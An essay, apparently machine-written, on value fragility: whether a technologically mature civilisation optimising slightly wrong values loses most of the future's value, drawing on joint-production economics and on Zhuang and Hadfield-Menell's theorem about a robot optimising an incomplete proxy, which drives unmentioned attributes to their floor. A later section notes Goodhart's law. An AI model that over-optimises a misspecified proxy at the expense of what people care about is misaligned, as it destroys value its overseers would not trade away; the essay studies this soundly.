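# Value fragility and the orthogonality of goods at technological maturity

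## The claims and the terms they use

Value fragility is the claim that if a civilisation pursues slightly wrong or incomplete values with great power and efficiency, its long-term future will be worth very little by the right values. The claim belongs to ethics and the theory of value. Its defenders usually combine it with claims about what such a civilisation would produce and how widely the value of the future could vary. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and one can accept some and reject the rest.

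Suppose a civilisation can turn a galaxy into whatever it likes. Its founders carefully tried to list everything worth having. They included happiness, knowledge, beauty, novelty, freedom and much else, but forgot friendship. Their descendants then use every star in the galaxy to make as much as possible of what is on the list. The result might be a splendid galaxy with one thing missing. Or there might be no friendship anywhere in it, even by accident, and everything else might be hollow without it. To decide, you would have to know whether friendship arises when nobody is trying to make it, which is roughly an engineering question, and what the other goods are worth without it, which can't be settled by engineering.

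In this report, a good is anything valuable for its own sake. This excludes money and medicine, which people want for what they bring. Philosophers disagree about which things are goods. Hedonists count only the quality of conscious experience, while others add knowledge, friendship or the appreciation of beauty. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, observe that this disagreement makes little practical difference today, because education or better health helps people on nearly every account. They expect the accounts to diverge in practice once a civilisation can design new kinds of beings from scratch.

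The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls that sort of capability technological maturity. A civilisation has reached it when its economic productivity and its control over nature are close to the most anyone could ever feasibly achieve. The definition covers only capability, so a mature civilisation might be wise or foolish, and it might leave most of its power unused.

### Putting a number on a future

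Writers on this subject constantly describe one future as worth half of another, or a hundredth of it. It isn't obvious what that means. Moorhouse and MacAskill give it a meaning by way of gambles. Future X is twice as good as future Y if an even chance of X or near-term extinction is exactly as good as getting Y for certain. They fix extinction at 0, and by extinction they mean that humanity dies out and no morally valuable successor takes its place. They fix the best feasible future at 1. The value of any future Y between the two is then the probability p at which a gamble on the best feasible future, with extinction as the losing outcome, is just as good as Y for certain:

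V(Y) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

A future worse than extinction gets a negative number.

The scale works only for moral views on which any two prospects are comparable and the ranking of prospects obeys the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Non-consequentialists can still use it, because it ranks outcomes by how good they are, and a person can accept that ranking while denying that we should always bring about the best outcome.

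Moorhouse and MacAskill also use "best feasible" in a technical sense, to mean a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. That is roughly the best outcome in ten thousand, which may be well short of the best that physics allows. A near-best future, which they also call a eutopia, has at least 90% of that value, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%. Crossing either threshold adds no extra value, so on their definition going from 0.10 to 0.20 is worth as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55.

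Zach Stein-Perlman, who argued in a short forum note that the future's value is nearly binary, uses a stricter threshold and slightly different end points. He calls a future near-optimal if it has at least 99% of the optimal value, and near-zero if it lies within 1% of zero on either side. He defines the optimum as what we could expect if we acted as well as possible given what we now know, and zero as any future in which nobody does anything of astronomical significance. Zero therefore includes many futures where people survive and live well on one planet. Because the end points differ, percentages on the two scales aren't exactly equivalent.

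A future can score very low and still be a good place to live. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, all of them wonderfully happy and almost entirely free, with war over and the Earth's nature restored. Suppose value is linear in resources, meaning that twice the resources, equally well used, give twice the value. The part of the universe that our descendants could affect holds about 20 billion galaxies. If the best feasible future fills all of them, a common-sense utopia around a single star scores very close to zero. Even a future at 1% of the optimum could contain 200 million galaxies in perfect use, and the people in it would have no reason to feel that anything had gone wrong. In this literature, "near-worthless" means worth very little compared with the best feasible future, but it is easy to misread the term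 as describing a wasteland.

If a wonderful future is worth only 0.01, then a 2% chance of the best feasible future, with a 98% chance of extinction, is better than having the wonderful future for certain, which is hard to accept. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) report that by their own common-sense intuitions, no future is so good that it would be worth a 99.9% risk of painless extinction when the alternative is a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Anyone who trusts that intuition has to value common-sense utopia at 0.001 or higher, which is vastly more than a linear view allows. They don't treat the intuition as decisive, and there are serious arguments for the linear view.

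### Four claims

With that scale in hand, here are the claims:

1. Goods are substitutes in production. They compete for the same resources, so making more of one means making less of another.
2. What nobody aims at, nobody gets. Efficient production of one good yields almost none of any other. This is the orthogonality of goods.
3. Losing one good makes the others worthless. At least one good is essential, in the sense that its complete absence brings the value of the whole to zero, however much there is of everything else.
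4. The future's value is nearly all or nothing. It will almost certainly be close to zero or very high, and no action can move it in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this Dichotomy.

Someone could easily come to hold all four claims by imagining a civilisation that fills a galaxy but forgets friendship. It uses every star for something else, and no friendship arises by accident. Because friendship is essential, the galaxy is worth nothing. If the civilisation had remembered friendship, it would have had nearly everything, so the future is either superb or worthless. Each of these claims can be false while the others are true, although they sound like one idea when told quickly.

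Two goods can compete for resources without being orthogonal. Suppose a star spent on happiness yields 100 units of happiness and 30 of knowledge, while a star spent on knowledge yields 100 of knowledge and 30 of happiness. Happiness and knowledge are substitutes in production, because moving a star from one to the other reduces the amount of the first. But a civilisation that cares only about happiness still gets 30 units of knowledge from each star. The by-product rate is the amount of a second good that someone produces without aiming for it when they spend resources on a first. Orthogonality requires this rate to be close to zero.

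Conversely, a civilisation can fail to produce a good even when that good doesn't compete with the ones it pursues. If happiness takes energy but no iron, and great sculpture takes only iron, the two goods don't compete. A civilisation that ignores sculpture still gets none, because it leaves the iron unused.

Even if both claims about production are true, no good is essential if value simply adds up, with a star used for knowledge worth exactly as much as a star used for friendship. The civilisation that forgot friendship has none of it but has lost no value, because its stars went to something just as good. If friendship is instead essential, but any large and happy society produces some without trying, that civilisation may have too little friendship, but it will not have the complete lack of it that would ruin the value of everything else.

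Dichotomy is also independent of the other claims. MacAskill and Assadi discuss a version of it on which value can't rise above some modest limit, so perhaps any civilisation that survives gets close to that limit, and the only real alternatives are extinction and success. They doubt that this works, but someone could hold it without believing that any good is essential or that by-products are rare. Conversely, friendship could be essential and the future's value could still fall anywhere between zero and the best possible. A civilisation might have a complete list of goods and give friendship a tenth of the attention it deserves. By definition, the total is zero when an essential good is completely absent, but the definition doesn't settle what happens when there is too little of it.

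MacAskill and Assadi define Dichotomy as the claim that the future, as things now stand, will probably be either superb or nearly worthless, and that this will remain so whatever anybody does. Someone who accepts the first half but thinks people could act to make a middling future likely therefore rejects Dichotomy.

### Two meanings of "substitute"

Much of the confusion between these claims comes from the word "substitutes", which has two senses here. Goods are substitutes in production when they compete for the same resources, and substitutes in value when more of one makes up for less of the other. Goods are complements in value when each is worth more if the other is present.

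Left and right shoes are highly complementary in use, since either is nearly useless alone, but they compete in production, because leather cut for one can't also go into the other. A manager told to maximise left shoes will produce nothing that anyone can wear. Grain and straw are the opposite case. One plant grows both, so a larger crop brings more of each, and a farmer who only wants to feed cattle can partly make up for a shortage of grain with extra straw.

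Value fragility is most plausible where goods are like left and right shoes, which compete for resources in production but depend on each other for their value. It therefore matters whether a claim that goods become substitutes at technological maturity means substitutes in production or in value. If all goods were perfect substitutes in value, leaving one off the list would lose little value as long as the others could be produced with about the same resources.

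### The other orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality of goods is a different claim from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is probably where readers who know the word "orthogonality" met it. Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. The orthogonality of goods is about what results when someone, whatever their intelligence, makes one thing very efficiently. Both names use a metaphor from geometry, where moving along one axis produces no movement along an axis at right angles to it.

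Either claim could be true without the other. If every sufficiently intelligent being came to want the right things, Bostrom's thesis would be false, but by-product rates might still be tiny. Those low rates wouldn't matter much, since such beings would pursue every good directly. If Bostrom is right but by-product rates are high, a highly intelligent being that wants only knowledge might still produce a vast amount of happiness.

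Eliezer Yudkowsky relied on a version of each claim in *Value is Fragile* (2009). Some of his critics thought no superintelligence would make the mistake of repeating one experience forever. He replied with a point about minds and their goals, that the human dislike of repetition is a quirk of our evolution which most possible minds would lack. He also made a point about production, that valuable things come into existence only because something that values them acts to create them.

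### Who made which claim

The best-known statement of the fragility claim is in Yudkowsky's essay: "A single blow and all value shatters." He added that not every single loss would do this, but that more than one could. Stein-Perlman claims in his note that goods are orthogonal and become near-perfect competitors for resources under mature technology, and he concludes that value is nearly binary. He expects different goals to be orthogonal whether or not value is fragile, so he, at least, treats orthogonality and fragility as separate claims. In August 2025 Moorhouse and MacAskill, writing for the research organisation Forethought, defended the weaker, related claim that the future's value behaves like a product of several factors, so one bad score can lose most of it. In January 2026 MacAskill and Assadi stated dichotomy precisely, traced the idea to Bostrom and rejected it. They argue against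 his principle that altruists should above all maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, which, according to the summary in Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, rests implicitly on a dichotomous picture of value. MacAskill has co-written both a defence of something close to fragility and an attack on the all-or-nothing view, which is consistent because even if very good futures are rare, other futures can have part of their value.

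## Why advanced technology might produce one good and almost none of the others

Whether friendship would appear in a galaxy that nobody built for it depends on how goods are made, which economists study using the production frontier. For two outputs and a fixed stock of resources, the frontier is the outer edge of the combinations a producer could make. A producer on the frontier can get more of one output only by giving up some of the other, and a producer inside it is wasting something. The textbook *Agricultural Production Economics* distinguishes competitive products, or substitutes in production, from joint products, which come out of a single process together.

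John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, gave coke and coal gas as an example of joint production, because heating coal to make gas also produces coke. He called mutton and wool joint products only "in a more partial sense". The link is only partial because farmers can change the proportions, as Alfred Marshall shows in *Principles of Economics* (1890). When foreign wool came into England, breeders crossed and selected their sheep to put on heavy weights of good meat at an early age, and accepted somewhat worse wool.

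In the earlier example, a star spent on happiness also gave 30 units of knowledge. Whether 30 is a lot depends on what the star would have given if someone had spent it on knowledge, so it helps to write the by-product rate as a ratio:

by-product rate = (second good from resources spent on the first) ÷ (second good from the same resources spent on the second)

Suppose a star spent on knowledge gives 100 units of knowledge, and a star spent on happiness gives 30 as a by-product, so the rate is 0.3. If better technology raises the 100 to a million but leaves the 30 unchanged, the rate drops to 0.00003. So if deliberate production improves enough, by-products can become negligible by comparison without shrinking.

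The rate can also differ by direction. A cow has to calve before she gives milk, so a dairy farmer always gets calves, but a farmer who raises calves for beef sells almost no milk.

### Stein-Perlman's two claims

Stein-Perlman puts his claim about substitutes in production in a footnote and says only that he expects it to be nearly true. He also expects that as technology improves, efficiently making a unit of one thing will yield very little of almost anything else as a by-product, and he counts minds and experiences as things. Fragility would be another reason to expect this, but he doesn't rely on it.

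Paul Christiano (2013) expresses a similar thought in *Why might the future be good?*, which contrasts two stories. In one, people who want good lives for themselves bargain with each other and create a world that is good to live in. In the other, altruists use their influence to create value on purpose. Christiano holds that the goodness of a world depends mostly on how much explicit effort goes into making it good, even when that effort is fairly small, which is close to saying that unintended value doesn't count for much.

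Stein-Perlman asserts his claims more than he demonstrates them. He calls the note a rough heuristic, says he strongly intuits the claim about by-products, and admits he is arguing from what he struggles to imagine. He asks readers who can imagine something else to describe it. Still, there are general reasons to think he is right, and some are fairly good.

### Why by-products might shrink

Suppose a civilisation wants only happiness, and its machines use a tenth of their energy to produce knowledge. If that knowledge doesn't help produce happiness, the civilisation can redirect the energy and get more happiness. It can keep doing this until the only knowledge left is what it needs for producing happiness, plus any that takes no resources away from happiness. Marshall noticed this last exception. He says a producer has no inducement to change the amount of a by-product if it is worthless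 and nobody has to pay to remove it.

This argument seems sound to me as far as it goes, but it settles less than it appears to.

Someone who thinks a happy mind must also understand a good deal about its world can accept every step of the argument and still expect the efficient production of happiness to yield a lot of understanding as a by-product. The argument implies that efficient production of one good eliminates whatever that good doesn't require, but it doesn't settle how much of the other goods it requires.

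Second, specialised designs usually beat general ones. A sheep bred for both wool and meat is a compromise, and a breeder who stops caring about wool can breed a better sheep for meat. Farmers face this compromise because they have to start from a whole animal. A civilisation that can assemble matter however it likes does not, so producing several goods together might turn out to be characteristic of crude processes.

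The range of possible designs is also vast. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the most valuable arrangement of resources could be anything from a planet that lasts for an epoch to a short burst of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Suppose one design in a million is excellent for happiness, and one in a million is excellent for knowledge. If the two traits are unrelated, the best design for happiness has a one-in-a-million chance of also being excellent for knowledge. But the traits may well be related. If both goods need a conscious mind that can pay attention to things, a design that does well on one is more likely to do well on the other, though nobody knows how much more likely.

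### What technology has separated and what it has joined

Mill's list of joint products also includes chickens and eggs. Poultry companies now breed one kind of bird for meat and another for eggs, and the males of the egg-laying breeds gain weight so slowly that many hatcheries kill them on their first day. Natural gas has replaced coal gas in most places and yields no coke, although many gas wells also yield oil. Drug companies used to extract insulin from the pancreases of slaughtered pigs and cattle, which tied the supply to the meat trade. They now make it in microbes that carry the human insulin gene. Marshall thought that if straw became worthless, farmers would try harder to grow wheat with more ear and less stalk. Twentieth-century breeders did produce such wheats, though largely to stop heavy ears from toppling the plant.

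There are just as many cases on the other side. Marshall reports that better ways of making and using cotton-seed oil had helped lower the price of cotton, and that inventors had found uses for straw that farmers in the American West previously burned. Some power stations now pipe their waste heat into nearby homes. WoolWise (2017) still offers a teaching unit on the economics of sheep that farmers keep for both wool and meat. Salvadori and Steedman's *Joint Production of Commodities* (1990) treats joint production as a major feature of the modern economy, so a century of progress after Marshall hadn't eliminated it.

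I draw the line between these cases at demand.

 

In every case where technology joined two products, somebody wanted both. Mills press cotton seed because people will buy the oil. When nobody wants the second product, as with the meat of a laying breed, producers let it dwindle. The history therefore gives some support to the claim that unwanted by-products shrink, but much less to the claim that a producer who wants two things will do best by making them separately. It also covers only food and fuel, which people want as means to other ends, so it may be a poor guide to friendship or understanding.

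### When the best plan is to make only one good

A civilisation that values several goods might still end up making only one of them. Suppose it divides one unit of resources between two goods, making x of the first and y of the second, so that x + y = 1. If the total value is x + 0.9y, substituting 1 − x for y gives 0.9 + 0.1x, which is highest when x = 1. The best plan therefore makes none of the second good, even though each unit of it is worth 90% as much as a unit of the first.

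Now add a process that makes both goods at once:

| Use of one unit of resources | x | y | Value (x + 0.9y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the first good | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Everything on the second good | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| An even split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| A process that yields 0.6 of each | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.14 |
| A process that yields a little less of the first and some of the second | 0.95 | 0.1 | 1.04 |

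The process that yields 0.6 of each beats specialisation, as does any process that yields more than about 0.53 of each, since 1.9 × 0.53 is just over 1. When value adds up and returns are constant, the best plan is to put everything into whichever process gives the most value per unit of resources, whether it makes one good or many. Stein-Perlman allows for this when he says we would pursue one good almost exclusively "unless there is some surprisingly good way to achieve them simultaneously". His conclusion depends on there being no such way, but he doesn't argue for this.

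A mixture can also be best without any joint process, if some resources suit one good better than the other. Mill considers a farmer who can grow three quarters of wheat or five quarters of oats with the same labour on any soil (a quarter is an old measure of grain). That farmer's frontier is a straight line. In reality, Mill says, stiff clay suits wheat and light sand suits oats. Suppose a clay field gives 3 of wheat or 4 of oats, and a sandy field gives 2 of wheat or 5 of oats. Growing only wheat gives 5, and growing only oats gives 9. Putting each crop on its best field gives 3 of wheat and 5 of oats, while a straight line between the two extremes would allow only 3.6 of oats with that much wheat. The frontier therefore bulges outwards, and a farmer who values both crops will often do best growing both.

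This suggests the best argument for Stein-Perlman's claim about substitutes. A mature civilisation could presumably turn any matter and energy into whatever it wanted, so it would have no resources that, like clay and sand, suit one good better than another, and its frontier would straighten. But this argument doesn't rule out joint processes, which can use perfectly interchangeable resources and still yield more than making the goods separately.

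Joint processes help people who want both goods, but orthogonality concerns what happens to a good that nobody is aiming at. A civilisation that cares only about x will reject the process that yields 0.6 of each good, because it can get 1 of x by specialising.

### Several goods in one life

Many of the goods philosophers list are features of lives. One person can have friends, understand physics and enjoy both, and it would be odd to imagine a civilisation making the friendship in one place and the enjoyment in another. A single life may be the kind of joint process that the specialisation result rules out.

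That depends on how much energy each good takes. Suppose it takes 8 units of energy to run a conscious mind at all, 1 more to make it blissful, and 1 more to give it deep knowledge. With 90 units, a civilisation can run ten minds that are only blissful, or nine that are blissful and knowledgeable. On the earlier weights, the ten are worth 10 and the nine are worth 9 + 8.1 = 17.1. Economists call the saving from producing goods together an economy of scope. The textbook chapter *Cost of Producing Multiple Goods* gives the example of a steer, which supplies both beef and a hide. A firm making the two separately would need two steers and more labour.

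On these numbers, the advantage disappears and specialising wins once a bare mind takes less than about 0.11 units of resources. A defender of orthogonality will expect a bare mind to need roughly that little. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe "happiness machines" that experience bliss without meaningful autonomy or growth, and if such machines are possible, most of the resources a human mind uses may have nothing to do with happiness. We don't know the minimum resources a conscious mind needs, so we don't know which side of the threshold a mature civilisation would be on.

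Sharing one-time investments gives a civilisation little reason to mix goods. Research and the first spacecraft may serve every good equally, but the resources they require are tiny per galaxy when spread over billions of galaxies. *Allocatable Fixed Factors* is right that a shared factor can link two products in another way.

*Allocatable Fixed Factors and Jointness in Agricultural Production* adds land to the usual causes of jointness, or links between the production of different goods, because an acre used for one crop is unavailable for another. A fixed number of stars would link all goods in the same way, by making them compete for resources.

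Whether two goods are orthogonal may also depend on which one a civilisation aims at. Friendship is usually pleasant, so a civilisation that aimed only at friendship would probably get a lot of happiness too. One that aimed only at happiness might get no friendship, if blissful minds can run alone. A narrow aim could therefore do much less damage if the good it targets tends to bring others with it.

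### Goods that help to make other things

Efficiency can't remove a good that production needs. Knowledge is the obvious candidate, since filling a galaxy with happiness would take a great deal of science. But this need may end once engineers have found the best design, because they can then copy it for billions of years without learning anything new, and the copies needn't understand how they work. How much this matters depends on what makes knowledge valuable. If the value lies in discoveries, a civilisation might make many of the important ones while preparing to pursue something else. But if it lies in minds that understand things, the by-product rate of knowledge could be close to zero.

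Novelty raises the same problem. One critic of Yudkowsky's essay argued that nearly any agent with goals would develop boredom on its own, because repeating the same thing keeps it from finding better ways to reach those goals. Yudkowsky replied that efficient search doesn't produce anything like human boredom, because an efficient searcher spends some resources finding the best option and the rest repeating it. His reply seems right for a fixed problem that can be fully solved. It is less convincing if the environment keeps changing, though even then an agent would explore only as much as its goals required.

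*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) applies this reasoning to almost everything people enjoy. Humour, music, games and parties may have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, partly by signalling health or status in ways that were hard to fake. Bostrom doubts that they will keep that role. Lenders already trust bank statements more than expensive watches, and in future an auditor might inspect a mind directly and certify its qualities, so songs and jokes would no longer be needed as signals. On this picture, agents would still cooperate because they would have to deal with each other, but they might do so without the warmth that now accompanies cooperation.

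Bostrom's most alarming example is the loss of consciousness. He imagines people who have copied their minds into software and begin to hire specialised modules for arithmetic, then for language, and eventually for decisions about their own lives. Those who prefer to keep doing these things themselves gradually lose out to more efficient competitors. The result could be an enormously wealthy and complex society in which nobody is conscious and nobody benefits.

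He doesn't claim that this will happen. Minds roughly like ours could remain the most efficient arrangement if a module for mathematics had to fit a particular module for language, and both had to fit the one that makes decisions. He sees no compelling reason to be confident of that, since human minds may be the best design only under the limits of human neurology. His argument is about competition between many agents, whereas Stein-Perlman has in mind a civilisation that optimises for something, but both depend on whether consciousness is part of the most efficient way to get things done. If it is, every capable worker would have an inner life, and orthogonality would fail for one of the most important goods.

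### Would suffering be a negligible by-product too?

If every capable worker had an inner life, that life might be miserable. Stein-Perlman expects both value and disvalue to be negligible side effects when people optimise for something else, and he can't reasonably imagine a future that someone has optimised for disvalue.

Carl Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, offers a way to think about the size of these side effects. He calls computing hardware that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy "hedonium", and hardware that produces the most pain per unit of energy "dolorium". Life on Earth uses a minute fraction of the Sun's output and produces pleasure and pain at a very low density compared with what technology might allow. Shulman thinks that even advanced computers doing other jobs would matter orders of magnitude less than hedonium or dolorium.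 A hedonistic utilitarian, who cares only about the total of pleasure minus pain, could then estimate the value of a colonised galaxy like this:

net pleasure ≈ (hedonium × H) − (dolorium × D)

Shulman's default guess is that the pleasure hedonium yields per unit of energy (H) equals the pain dolorium yields per unit of energy (D). Evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because an animal loses more offspring from a deadly injury than it gains from a single mating, but he sees no reason for designers to copy that pattern. A commenter objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so pleasure might be intrinsically harder to produce. Shulman answered that evolution linked pain to damage, and artificial minds needn't have that link.

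Other critics question the units. Knutsson (2017) points out that nobody could say whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient without first defining a unit of each, and he thinks the same is true of pleasure and pain. He adds that Shulman leaves out the resources needed to build the hardware, which could be lower for pain. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* raises the possibility that no pleasure is better than complete contentment, in which case the best pleasure might be far less intense than the worst suffering. These objections also apply to by-product rates, because any figure for happiness or suffering per star depends on a unit that nobody has defined.

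The more damaging comment here on Shulman's post is about competition. The commenter argues that if colonists compete and evolve freely, selection will work against anyone who devotes much of their resources to hedonium or dolorium, and both may exist only in small amounts. Most pleasure and suffering could then be side effects. Suppose, for illustration, that a working mind suffers a thousandth as much per unit of energy as dolorium does, and that H = D. If a civilisation puts 1% of its energy into hedonium and the rest into work, the pleasure outweighs the suffering about ten to one. If it puts in only 0.01%, the suffering outweighs the pleasure about ten to one, even though the by-product rate is the same. A rate of one in a thousand would count as near zero on Stein-Perlman's scale, but over 20 billion galaxies it would produce as much suffering as 20 million galaxies of pure dolorium.

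People disagree about whether workers would make up much of the population. A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* expects most beings to exist for reasons other than economic production. But production makes further production possible, while consumption uses resources up, so a growing civilisation might contain far more working minds than idle ones.

It is also unclear whether the workers would suffer. In his 2004 paper, Bostrom describes a future of endless, repetitive drudgery to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he warns against assuming that a software copy of a human mind would hate such a life just because we would. The worker's own feelings are what matter, and people who build or select workers could choose minds that love the job.

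The theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, gives some reason to think that minds could work well without suffering. As the blogger bshlgrs (2016) points out, adding the same amount to every reward leaves an agent's behaviour unchanged, at least if the agent can't affect how long it keeps running. An agent whose rewards run from −5 to 5 will then act like one whose rewards run from 0 to 10. If positive and negative rewards correspond to pleasure and pain, which is a large assumption, good work doesn't require suffering. *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* discusses the related idea of minds that run on "gradients of bliss", moving between better and worse kinds of happiness, but expresses doubt that our robot descendants would care enough to build them. If happy and miserable workers cost the same and work equally well, employers who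 don't care which they use could fill the galaxy with either.

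## What happens to a good that the optimiser leaves out or misweighs

A civilisation can leave a good such as friendship off its list of goods, or include it but give it too little weight. The second mistake is sometimes milder than the first, but how bad either mistake is depends on whether each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last.

### Forgetting a good and underrating it

Take a civilisation that divides one unit of resources between two goods, x and y. Each has diminishing returns, so the tenth galaxy of friendship adds less than the first did. A simple formula with this property is:

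true value = √x + √y, where x + y = 1

The best plan is an even split, which gives about 1.41. If the civilisation believes that x matters twice as much as it does, it will maximise 2√x + √y instead. This total is highest when x is four times y, so the civilisation spends 80% on x and 20% on y. The true value of this split is 0.89 + 0.45 = 1.34, or 95% of the best possible. If the civilisation forgets y, it spends everything on x and gets a true value of 1, or 71% of the best possible.

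Doubling a weight does little damage because the civilisation still makes some y, and the first units of y are worth the most. Even a civilisation that overrated x tenfold would keep 77% of the achievable value. For the same reason, a civilisation that ignored y would keep about 78% instead of 71% if the by-product rate were just 0.01.

Leaving out a good isn't always worse than misweighing one. With ten equally important goods of this kind, an optimiser that leaves out one keeps √(9/10) of the value, again 95%, while an optimiser that includes only one keeps 32%. The loss therefore depends on how many goods are left out, at least when the goods simply add up and none is essential.

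### A theorem about incomplete goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a more general result about omission in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a human can change the world only through a robot and can't tell the robot everything that matters. The mathematics also applies to agents that aren't machines.

A state of the world in their model is a list of L numbers, called attributes, each measuring something the human cares about. The human's utility U rises whenever any attribute rises. A state is feasible only if a constraint function C, which also rises with every attribute, is at most zero. Each attribute has a lower bound. The human gives the robot a proxy, a stand-in for U that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states, until the proxy is as high as it can go or is growing without limit.

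Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume, without arguing for it, that C rises with every attribute. The robot can then always reduce one attribute and use the freed capacity to increase another, which makes the goods substitutes in production. The assumption fails in the earlier example where sculpture takes only iron and happiness takes none, and when a single process yields two goods in fixed proportions.

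Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends up at its lower bound. Otherwise the robot could still raise the proxy by lowering that attribute, just as a civilisation that wants only happiness can redirect energy from knowledge that doesn't add to it. They point out that the result needn't be bad for the human, whose gains might exceed the losses.

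The second theorem gives the conditions under which the outcome is bad. For every level of utility u, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact, which here means roughly that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than u. If this holds, and at least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough, optimising the proxy eventually pushes true utility below u. Since u can be any number, there is no limit to how bad the outcome can be.

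The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among those at least as good as u, which exists because the set is compact. Lowering an unmentioned attribute of that state slightly and raising a mentioned one gives a feasible state with a higher proxy score. The proxy's maximum is therefore higher than the score of any state at least as good as u, so a robot that keeps improving its score must eventually let utility fall below u. Conversely, if the set is unbounded, some proxy can be optimised to the limit while true utility keeps returning to u or higher.

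Diminishing returns can satisfy the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by how much of the constraint that increase uses up. The set is compact if utility and constraint use both add up across attributes, raising any attribute by one unit always uses up at least some fixed amount of the constraint, and sensitivities fall steadily towards zero as attributes grow. It isn't compact if utility is x + y, the constraint is x + y ≤ 1, and neither attribute has a floor, because the robot could then swap y for x forever without losing utility.

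The condition about lower bounds matters even more for the goods in this report, because utility can fall without limit only if some attribute can, and there can't be less friendship than none. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy.

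Suppose the four attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and none can fall below zero. Utility starts at 16. As the system raises the first two together at the expense of the others, utility rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement quality are each at 7.07 and the other two are at zero. The designers end up worse off than they started, but they keep 71% of the best possible utility. This matches the earlier figure because each attribute is the square root of the resources it uses, and the designers have again left out half the goods.

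When goods can't go below zero, the theorem shows that a good the optimiser leaves out disappears, but not that the remaining goods become worthless. Well-being is a partial exception, because a life can be worse than nothing. But the theorem would apply to misery only if making people more miserable kept freeing resources for something the optimiser wanted.

### Remedies in the model

One remedy is to forbid the robot to change anything that the proxy doesn't mention. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, provided that the proxy correctly values the attributes it mentions when the others are held fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is hard to do for a large and unknown set of attributes. The remedy would also help less with a galaxy than with a website, because it only preserves what already exists. A rule that preserved all the friendship now on Earth would prevent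 a terrible loss to the people here, but the galaxies could still be filled with other things and contain no friendship.

Another remedy is to let the human revise the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This guarantees nothing if the robot might destroy a huge amount of one good for a tiny gain in another, and in that case the safest choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces attributes left out of the proxy only to increase those included in it. The human can then put the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity in the proxy, and small steps will make things better.

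In the example with square roots, if you start with 0.9 of x and 0.1 of y and can name only one good at a time, you name y, because another unit of y is worth three times as much as another unit of x. True value rises from 1.26 to 1.41 as the two become equal, and then you switch the robot off. If you left it running, it would convert the rest of the x as well, and true value would fall to 1. The two remedies can be combined by letting the robot trade only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive while everything else stays fixed. This leads to the best possible state if returns are diminishing and costs are suitably well behaved.

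*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among several that discuss limiting how strongly a system optimises. In the website example, stopping at the right moment would have been enough. But somebody has to recognise that moment, and a civilisation that has forgotten friendship may have nobody left who would. They also have to be able to act before the robot has gone too far.

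### When value is linear

Diminishing returns make forgetting a good a serious mistake, but they limit the harm from giving some weight to something worthless. Suppose the civilisation's list of goods includes a worthless, simple repeating pattern. The civilisation rates one copy at only a thousandth of one happy life, but it could make ten thousand copies with the resources for one happy life.

If the civilisation's values are linear in resources, it spends everything on patterns, because they give 10 points where a happy life gives 1. If it applies square roots to the patterns as well as to the two real goods, the patterns contribute 0.001 × √(10,000z), or 0.1√z, where z is their share of resources. The civilisation then spends only about 0.5% of its resources on patterns and loses almost nothing.

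| Mistake | Value kept if true value is √x + √y | Value kept if true value is x + y |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling the weight on x | 95% | 100% |
| Leaving out y | 71% | 100% |
| Rating a cheap, worthless pattern at a thousandth of a real good | 99.75% | 0% |

The linear column has two perfect scores because x and y are equally good uses of resources. If y were worth 0.9 per unit, an optimiser that overrated it by 12% would move all the resources to it but lose only a tenth of the value. A tiny error can therefore completely change what a linear optimiser does, yet the loss may still be small. The optimiser loses almost all the value only when a nearly worthless option takes so few resources per unit that a small error per unit becomes a large error per galaxy.

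This makes "slightly wrong values" ambiguous. Let V be the true value of each possible future and W the civilisation's mistaken estimate of it, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If B is the best future and M is the one the civilisation chooses, then:

V(M) ≥ W(M) − ε ≥ W(B) − ε ≥ V(B) − 2ε

The middle step holds because the civilisation chose M, so it can't have rated B higher. If the best feasible future is worth 1, a civilisation whose ratings were never off by more than 0.02 would get a future worth at least 0.96, which is near-best, however hard it optimised. The argument for fragility therefore works only if the civilisation's values are about right in most cases but badly wrong in a few, and its search is thorough enough to find those few.

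### Why a wider search can make things worse

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it. Two of them matter most here, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains how they differ.

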